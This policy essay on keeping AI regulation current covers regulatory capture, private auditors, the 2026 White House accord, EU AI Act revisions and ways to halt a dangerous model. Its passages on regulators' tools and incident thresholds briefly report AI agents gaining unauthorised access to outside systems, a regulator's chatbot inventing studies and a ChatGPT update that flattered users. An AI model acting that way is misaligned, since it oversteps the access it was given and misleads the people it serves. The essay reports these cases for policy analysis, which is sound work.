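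Having inspectors on site does not guarantee that the regulator will notice a problem or act on it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection largely to spare its owner the cost.

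### Regulatory capture

The decision at Davis-Besse looks like regulatory capture, which can happen without bribery when officials spend most of their time with the companies they regulate, rely on them for facts and come to see problems as they do. The pay gap makes capture more likely, because an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

AI companies could begin to capture their regulator by influencing how it measures their systems. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop the evaluation methods it lacks jointly with the companies it evaluates. Khan considers this unnecessary because the government could acquire the access, methods and staff to do the work itself, though more slowly. She also warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. When an American agency revises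 a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, which lets other people see what the companies asked for.

Politicians can also influence a regulator. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A White House that wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that one of their models is dangerous. The centre's silence makes such influence harder to judge, because outsiders can no longer compare its findings with the government's actions.

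Well-known protections include fixed terms for an agency's head and a waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated. Publishing test results, with dangerous details removed, is probably more useful than either because it lets independent researchers notice when an agency has been too lenient.

### Government testers or independent verifiers

Governments that lack enough testers can let private bodies do much of the work. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and verification. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collects supporters' arguments for the bill. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks outside evaluation is a good way to build capacity fast. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that independent verifiers let oversight change as quickly as the technology. Private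 firms can also at least partly match industry salaries and hire without civil service procedures.

Khan is less sure that this would be quick. The private assessors in OpenAI's plan barely exist yet, so someone would have to set standards for them, certify them and train them. With only about five frontier developers to cover, a government team could be faster and more independent. Government also has resources that no private firm can buy, including classified intelligence and weapons expertise, which a tester needs to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work. However, officials would first have to sort out security clearances and the sharing of secret data between agencies.

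The work can be divided by who has the relevant knowledge. Government staff are best placed to test AI systems for risks involving weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Private verifiers can check whether a developer has the safeguards it describes, keeps complete logs and has fixed the faults it found. These checks are closer to what auditors of company security already do.

A regulator that uses private verifiers still needs expert officials. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new designs. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the agency had not fully understood the flight-control software involved. The agency was poorly placed to notice what Boeing had left out because it had delegated so much of the work.

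### How a regulatory market would work

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have the most developed proposal for private oversight. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) would have governments hand over the writing of detailed rules as well as the checking. It would work like this:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. It does not prescribe how to achieve them.
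2. Private regulators apply for licences. To get one, a regulator must convince the government that its methods will produce those outcomes.
3. The law requires each company to hire a licensed regulator, but the company may choose which one and may switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients, inspects them and penalises those that fall short. It competes with other regulators by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the same outcomes.
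5. The government watches the results and can suspend or cancel the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the targets.

If this worked, it would deal with much of the pacing problem. A private regulator could change its tests in a week, while the legislature would only have to revisit the outcomes, which change slowly. Competition would encourage investment in better testing tools. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes such arrangements, praised the FRONTIER Act for moving towards a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

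Outcomes are a weak guide for the worst risks, though. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a careful one a 0.1 per cent chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 95 per cent chance of a spotless record (0.99^5). The government would have no way to tell the two apart from their records, and companies would prefer whichever demanded less.

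The government could instead measure things that happen often enough to count. It could hide known flaws in test models and see what share each regulator finds, or compare regulators by how often their clients' AI agents enter outside systems without permission. Poor results would be a good reason to cancel a regulator's licence, though good results would not prove that it could prevent a catastrophe.

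The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. If private regulators had only five developers to compete for, a regulator that lost one as a client might lose a fifth of its income or more, and each developer would know this. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators may compete by being lenient, and they rely on the government to stop it, which again requires a government with enough skilled people.

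### Auditors chosen by their clients

There is good evidence that auditors underreport violations when the companies they check choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment on 473 plants there from 2009 to 2011 and published it in 2013. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did.

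The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly selected group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show which mattered most. But the auditors in both groups came from the same profession, so the way plants hired and paid them was enough to produce false reports.

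Financial auditing has a similar history. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and set up a public body to inspect auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, but their auditors are under much closer supervision.

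AI audits would be more exposed to this pressure than either. The particles in a factory's smoke can be measured and compared with a legal limit, but an auditor of a frontier developer often has to judge whether a safeguard is "adequate", and can be generous without writing anything false. The result also depends on how much the developer lets the auditor see.

A law could require developers to pay into a common fund. The regulator would use it to hire auditors, assign them to developers, and reassign them every few years. Officials would repeat a sample of the audits. This would cost developers no more than hiring their own auditors. It would lose the benefits of auditors competing for clients, but the Gujarat results suggest that this competition may do more harm than good.

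### The SI Force's deadline

American policy has gone the other way. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls on each model during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

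The Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is now following this up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to the president and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, which would make its answers due around mid-February 2027.

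In early December the White House published dates for the accord's promises, which the companies had agreed with the SI Force. The dates appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
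| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The SI Force coordinates federal policy and has no legal power of its own to make a developer keep these dates. Some of its members have legal power through their own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a developer that falsely advertised a clean audit would risk a lawsuit. A developer that admitted missing the deadline would probably face only embarrassment.

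Companies can also keep the promise without achieving much. Each must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but as Stan notes, the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could satisfy it with audits of very different quality, and one of them might use the firm that designed its controls. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may offer them, but what happened with Enron's auditor supports her objection. Tom Wheeler's broader criticism, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), is that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

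Even so, the deadline may be useful. Auditors will gain experience inside the leading developers a year before Illinois's audit duty begins, and legislators will be able to see what the companies asked the auditors to examine.

### AI in the regulator's office

Regulators could also use AI to get more done with their existing staff. If AI halved the work in the earlier example to 20 staff-weeks per evaluation, 36 people could cover all 30 releases with time to spare.

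Some agencies have started by using AI to read and summarise documents. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, a chatbot that summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and helps review plans for clinical trials. The following month, employees told CNN that it sometimes invented studies. San Francisco used AI more carefully. The city attorney's office worked with Stanford researchers to search the city's laws for every report that officials were required to write. The tool found about 500, and the city attorney proposed to drop or combine more than a third. This worked well partly because lawyers could check each result.

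Searching a developer's records is a similar task. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in July found six with unauthorised access. Suppose an AI tool caught all six and raised a false alarm on one run in a thousand. Staff would have to read about 147 records, most of them harmless, which would take two people a few days. If the tool raised a false alarm on one run in a hundred, they would have to read about 1,400. The regulator would also need to know how many real cases the tool missed, which it could estimate by planting known cases in the records.

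AI can also speed up rule-writing, but by less than its advocates hope. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. But drafting is rarely the slowest stage. For the EU's AI Act, it took 14 of the 53 months between the European Commission's white paper and the law's entry into force, so instant drafting would have saved about a quarter of the time. Most of the remaining time went to negotiation, in which legislators work out what they are willing to accept.

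*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on research into digital government to argue that AI tools bring benefits only if agencies also change their routines and make clear who is accountable. High scores on benchmarks do not make a model reliable inside an institution. Australia's experience shows the harm automation can do without those safeguards. From 2015 its welfare agency used a simple computer program to estimate people's incomes and demand money back, and it raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned the scheme. The program was far cruder than today's AI, but the errors spread because nobody checked each case, which was also why the scheme looked efficient.

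Unlike a welfare agency, an AI regulator would get its best tools from the companies it regulates. Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, ran on Anthropic's Claude at launch. A regulator that used Claude to examine Anthropic would be relying on the company's product to find the company's faults, and its questions might reveal what it was looking for. Using a rival's model removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though models trained in similar ways may miss the same faults. An open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would keep the questions private but would be somewhat less capable. For important findings, it would be sensible to run two unrelated models and have a person read the original records.

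Enforcement could also become too thorough. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expects AI agents to enforce law as well as be subject to it, and argues that their superhuman capacity to gather information and enforce rules would both strengthen and undermine institutions built on the rule of law. Legislators write many rules assuming that officials will overlook trivial breaches, and often set penalties high because they expect few offenders to be caught. An AI tool that read every log at a frontier developer might find thousands of small departures from the developer's safety framework. If the regulator pursued them all, companies would write vaguer frameworks and keep fewer records, and the regulator would know less. The regulator would need to publish criteria for which breaches matter, and the decision to penalise a company should stay with a person who can explain it in court.

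## Writing rules that can be changed quickly

Even an expert regulator has to apply existing rules, and some rules on AI go out of date within months. If a rule stays suitable only until models' time horizons have grown tenfold, it will last about a year at the present pace. Legislators therefore need to know which legal instruments an authority can revise within a year, and what they lose by relying on such instruments.

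### How long each instrument takes

| Instrument | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US agency rule | 16 rules examined by the Government Accountability Office | About 4 years on average |
| Technical standard | First AI Act standard, from request to legal effect | 41 months |
| New statute | AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |
| Delegated act | EU rules on researchers' access to platform data, from published draft to entry into force | 12 months |
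| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models, from first meeting to publication | 9 months |
| Amending statute | Digital Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months |
| Guidance | EU guidelines on general-purpose models, from consultation to publication | 3 months |
| Automatic threshold | US merger notification threshold, from yearly announcement to effect | 6 weeks |

This ranking is rough because the periods start at different points. For example, the European Commission first asked for views on the delegated act 18 months before it published the draft. But an instrument's place in the legal hierarchy is clearly a poor guide to how long it takes. The EU amended the AI Act in eight months, while the first technical standard under the act took more than three years.

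The Commission can use delegated acts to change the AI Act's compute threshold or its list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, restates the procedure. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both say earlier that they will not object, the act can take effect at once. Adding to the list of banned practices, however, requires a new statute.

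Authorities can issue guidance quickly because it isn't legally binding. It tells companies how an authority reads the law, but a court may read the law differently. Guidance can still be late. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, the Commission missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed.

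A law can adjust its thresholds automatically, without a new decision each time. American companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain size. Congress set that threshold at $50 million in 2000 and tied it to the size of the economy, so by 2025 it had risen to $126.4 million without another vote. A legislature could tie a compute threshold to progress in algorithms in the same way, but there is no official statistic for that progress, and researchers' estimates differ widely. If a law lowered its threshold tenfold each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold, after two years the threshold would be about 11 times too low (10² / 3²), and the law would cover many harmless models.

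### Principles and detailed rules

A statute needs less revision if it states a principle, such as a duty to take reasonable care, instead of a detailed rule, such as a list of tests to run. In 1992 the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared how much work the two involve. A detailed rule is hard to write but easy to apply, because companies and courts can read what it requires. A principle is easy to write, but someone has to work out what it means in each case. Detailed rules are therefore worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

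By this reasoning, frontier models are poor candidates for detailed rules in statute. If developers release 30 a year and a test stays useful for seven months, a regulator will use the test fewer than 20 times before having to replace it. Software that screens job applicants is a better candidate, since thousands of employers use it for much the same purpose.

But principles depend heavily on the good faith of the companies that interpret them. Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles before the banking crisis of 2008. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, concluded in 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". A developer in a close race with competitors will also be tempted to interpret "reasonable care" in its own favour, and the regulator may not find out until after release.

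The usual compromise is to put broad duties in the statute and the details in documents that are easier to change. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One commitment in the code of practice requires them to decide who is responsible for this work. It divides the work into overseeing risk, managing the risks of particular activities, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and independently checking that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment and provides a detailed checklist. The Commission could rewrite the checklist in weeks without changing the code or the act.

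### Why the AI Act's standards were late

Such a compromise fails if the details aren't ready when the duty begins. Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by combining broad legal requirements with technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise. A company may comply by other means, but then it has to prove they are good enough.

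In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, requirements that no existing standard covered, and the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. He also describes heated arguments among the committee's hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

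In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to save time. If national members supported a draft at the consultation stage, the standards bodies would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This gets a usable standard out sooner, but companies may have to redesign their procedures when the next version corrects flaws in the first.

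After a standard is published, the European Commission checks it against the act before giving it legal effect, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The first standard covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its systems in order. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October. The other standards were still unfinished that month.

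The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the code of practice instead, although following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. The code is probably the better choice for frontier models, because a standards committee that needs three years to agree on administrative procedures is too slow to keep a test for dangerous capabilities up to date.

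### Building revision into the law

Legislators can schedule revision by including a review clause, which obliges someone to re-examine a law at set intervals. Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for fine particles in 1997 and tightened it in 2006, 2012 and 2024 as evidence of harm accumulated. But it often missed its deadlines, and it completed the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association sued and won a court order. In 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

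The clause had some effect because outsiders could enforce it in court. The AI Act's version is weaker. The Commission must consider each year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need to change, but it does not have to change them. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

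A sunset clause goes further by ending a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two became the basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden's leaks revealed to the public in 2013. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress renewed it but banned bulk collection. The deadline gave critics an opportunity, but they could use it only because of what the leaks had revealed.

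Sunset clauses can also remove rules that nobody wants to lose. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget, and it stayed out of force for six weeks. In AI law, an expiry date makes sense for a particular test that will soon be obsolete. Putting one on a regulator's basic power to demand information would be reckless, because developers could hope to hold out until the power expired.

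Regulatory sandboxes let officials learn before they write or revise rules. Companies test products in them, sometimes with relief from certain rules. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies that entered it raised about 15 per cent more capital over the following two years. This shows that sandboxes can help companies, but it is little evidence of whether the regulator wrote better rules as a result. Spain's trial of an AI sandbox offers some evidence of better rules, because the authorities used it to produce practical guides to the AI Act.

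The act originally required every EU country to have a sandbox by August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. A sandbox suits a hospital tool that doctors can try on a few wards. It is less useful for a frontier model, whose worst effects may appear only when millions of people use it, or may be too dangerous to allow even in a trial.

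Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, wants revisions of AI law to depend on data instead of the calendar. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, he argues that yearly reviews are too infrequent, that delegated acts are slow and often politicised, and that the Commission creates a bottleneck by deciding what to revise. He proposes that companies report machine-readable data, and that legislators set thresholds for revising the law, such as a number of incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies.

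Germany has used this approach for solar power. From 2012, the guaranteed price for electricity from new solar panels fell automatically each month, and fell faster if people had recently installed more panels than the government planned. Installations dropped from more than 7 gigawatts in 2012 to about 2 in 2014, which was below the target, though the government had also cut the price directly. The automatic changes needed no new legislation because the formula was already in the law. If a threshold only obliges legislators to start revising, it speeds up the decision to act but not drafting or adoption, where most of the delay occurs.

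For AI, a legislature could specify in advance, for example, that if developers reported three cases of agents breaking into outside systems within six months, every developer would have to start searching its agents' records each month. But AI incidents are harder to count than solar panels connected to the grid, because they come to light mainly through the companies that would face the stricter rule, and those companies would have a reason to report fewer. The count would therefore have to include incidents that outsiders discover, as researchers did with OpenAI's agents.

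### Approving changes in advance

American medical regulators have applied planned revision to AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. This would seriously hinder software that improves as it learns from new data. In 2020 the FDA therefore approved both an AI program that guides users through heart ultrasound scans and a plan for changing it later. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022.

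In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking permission again. Any other significant change needs a new review. Little evidence has been published so far on how patients fare when manufacturers use these plans, so the FDA's experience mainly shows that regulators can run such a system.

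The AI Act already contains a similar rule. A high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment when it changes, provided its maker set out the changes in advance and they were part of the original assessment. For frontier models, this method would suit routine updates, such as a better filter for harmful requests, but not a new generation of model. A frontier developer cannot list in advance the abilities that a much larger training run will produce, whereas the maker of an ultrasound program knows what the program is for and can measure whether an update makes it more accurate.

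A larger precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It first required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. It also set up regular scientific assessments and let a two-thirds majority tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list. These changes bound every member without new ratification. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000 and in 1992 moved the date for rich countries up to 1996, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

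As in the ozone case, a few large companies make the AI products that matter most, which is an advantage for regulators. But scientists could measure ozone directly, and there is no comparable measure of AI's danger. Ozone manufacturers also had substitutes to sell, while AI developers have none that would let them give up more capable models without losing business. Rules also didn't have to change as quickly in 1990, when three years was a short time. The ozone treaty's division of powers is still worth copying. A quick procedure can adjust the level of an existing duty, as the Commission can with the compute threshold, while a new duty goes through the full process.

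### The Digital Omnibus as a test case

The Digital Omnibus shows how fast even the full process can be. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament voted on its position on 26 March, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the two sides expected a deal in late April but disagreed over products already covered by safety law. They reached a deal on 7 May.

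Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Final adoption followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Subject | Before | After | Effect |
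|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, listed uses | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 | Looser |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 | Looser |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take steps to support it | Looser |
| Marking AI-generated content, existing systems | From August 2026 | From December 2026 | Looser |
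| Machinery | AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law will contain equivalent rules | Looser for now |
| Systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 | Tighter |
| AI Office's supervision of systems built on a company's own model | Model and system from the same company | Also covers companies in the same group | Tighter |

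Administrative failures, not new evidence about AI, delayed the high-risk duties. According to the law's preamble, the causes were late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

The Commission had proposed flexible start dates. Duties for listed uses would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and duties for products after 12 months, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could complicate matters. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates, which let companies plan. Flexible dates would also have given companies on the standards committee a reason to work slowly, at least until the latest date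 arrived. But if the standards are unfinished in late 2027, legislators will face the same pressure to postpone again. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU has only delayed the problem, and that the act will still ask too much of high-risk systems when the new dates arrive.

The ban, by contrast, responded to something AI had begun to do. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The Commission's proposal had contained no ban, but legislators added one after the scandal (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It took effect on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal broke (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026), whereas regulating general-purpose models took years. The yearly review of banned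 practices gave legislators a reason to cite in the preamble, but the scandal seems to have mattered much more.

The ban is a good example of a prohibition drafted so that it can stay current. It covers systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers other systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are judged by the state of the art, so the law will require better ones as they become available, without another amendment.

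Legislators could move this fast partly because they had a deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they separated the AI changes from a wider package to finish before August. The Commission had proposed changes to data protection and other digital laws on the same day as the AI changes, and those were still being negotiated when the AI changes took effect.

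Moving quickly also meant gathering less evidence. Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Commission held quite brief consultations and did no separate impact assessment, arguing that its amendments were technical. The Commission estimated that companies would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this came from weakening the duty to ensure staff know enough about AI, which was not really a technical change.

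Legislators can pass a postponement especially quickly because it needs little more than a new date. To add a ban, they must define what it covers, which took pages of explanation even for a practice that almost everyone condemned. A fast procedure may therefore loosen duties more often than it tightens them, unless the law requires the same evidence for both.

### The case for soft law

Some scholars would avoid much of this by relying on soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and private standards that no court can directly enforce. Marchant, who described the pacing problem in 2011, makes this case in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Soft law can cross borders, and organizations can try a rule and drop it if it fails. Waiting for binding law can also leave a technology with no specific rules. Marchant recalls people insisting around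 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it.

In his view, soft law is more than self-regulation. Leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards, which is a strong incentive for people whose careers depend on publishing. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a guideline, and courts can hold a company liable for harm it caused by not following established practice.

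Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure their commitments were met. The more effective ones had credible indirect enforcement, and people saw them as legitimate. Marchant concedes that guidelines work less well when following them would hurt profits.

That concession is a serious problem for frontier AI, where the most important precautions may require a company to delay a product. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the promises they made to the White House two years earlier. The average score was 53 per cent overall, but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights from theft, which is expensive and brings in no customers. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they received credit for, though the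 public could not rely on precautions it had no way to see.

Some companies reserve the right to change their safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision. Such an exception makes a commitment least protective when competition is strongest.

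Soft law works better when a statute backs it. When Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, the AI Act's duties still applied to it, and it had to show in another way that it met them. A code can therefore be voluntary and quick to revise while the duty remains binding. The Digital Omnibus slightly weakened this arrangement by removing the Commission's power to formally approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU. The Commission could have used that power to extend a good code to companies that refused to sign.

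### The limits of flexibility

Companies need to know what the law will require before they spend money on complying. A developer may need a year to build a testing programme, and if the rules change every six months, the programme will be out of date before it is finished. Unpredictable delays also reward companies that put off preparing. Those that got ready for the AI Act's high-risk duties by August 2026 paid for work that less diligent competitors could postpone, so more companies may wait next time. Regulators can reduce the problem by changing rules on a published schedule, except in an emergency, and by keeping the basic duties stable while they revise tests and thresholds.

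Quick instruments also move decisions away from elected legislators. In the EU, a delegated act may change only "non-essential" parts of a statute, and Parliament or the Council can revoke the power to make one at any time. The AI Act grants this power for five years, and it renews automatically unless either body objects. These checks seem adequate for adjusting a number, but they do not apply to technical standards, which may affect companies' behaviour as much as delegated acts do.

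American agencies have had less freedom to interpret statutes since June 2024. Until then, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on that decision to strike down rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. A court could likewise strike down a rule that stretched a statute about chatbots to cover a new kind of AI. Another 2024 Supreme Court decision lets newly affected companies challenge rules that are many years old.

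Congress can still delegate power if it says so clearly, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission. An AI statute should therefore state that the agency may change the compute threshold, the required tests and the reportable incidents, and list what the agency must consider when it changes them. A vague grant of authority would leave each update open to years of litigation.

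Every revision also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. Niestadt describes how, during the Omnibus negotiations, telecoms companies asked for high-risk duties to start a full year after the standards were ready, while consumer and civil rights groups opposed delay. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, asked for the two fixed dates that legislators eventually chose. The Commission had already proposed those dates as the latest the duties could start, so this does not prove that CCIA Europe's lobbying worked. Campaigners did win back a simplified version of a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to drop. But unlike large companies, most campaign groups cannot afford to send experts to every meeting for years.

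The imbalance is harder to see in technical committees, which attract little press attention. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, followed a complaint about the drafting of the AI Act's standards. The Ombudsman says the complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee. Publishing committee members' employers and the changes they propose would be a simple remedy that need not slow the work.

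Britain's drug laws offer a way to combine speed with these safeguards. Chemists used to evade the laws by slightly altering a banned substance, much as a developer might train a model to stay just below a threshold. Since 2011, ministers have been able to ban a new drug for up to a year while experts study it. They first used the power in April 2012 against methoxetamine, a substitute for ketamine, and Parliament made the ban permanent the following February. An AI regulator with a similar power could tighten a test or a reporting duty immediately. The change would lapse after a year unless the regulator had published its evidence, consulted the public and confirmed the rule through the normal procedure.

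## Stopping a dangerous model in time

Revising a rule takes weeks at best. If a new model turns out to help amateurs break into power stations, the regulator has to keep people from using it in the meantime. A law can require approval before release, let an agency order a halt on its own, require the agency to persuade a court first, or allow a recall after release. It can also combine these.

### Who has to prove what

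Under an approval system, usually called licensing, a developer may not release a model until it convinces the regulator that the model is safe enough. The regulator can therefore keep a product off the market without proving it dangerous. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence. She was still asking in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in other countries.

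The disadvantage of requiring approval before release is delay. The FDA now aims to review an ordinary new drug in ten months. At the current pace, AI time horizons would grow about sevenfold during such a review, so an AI regulator would have to decide within weeks.

Under a halt-order system, developers can release models freely unless the agency finds grounds to stop one. Ordinary releases go faster, but officials may hesitate when the evidence is incomplete. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated internally that about 15 more aircraft might crash over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the agency grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

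If the agency needs a court order, it must convince a judge. Courts can move quickly. In June 1971 the US government asked judges to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government 15 days later. But those judges could read the documents, while a judge in an AI case would have to weigh test results on which experts disagreed.

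Recall applies to a product already in use, and the regulator usually has to show a defect. It comes too late for open-weight models, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it very quickly. OpenAI, for example, released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began removing it three days later.

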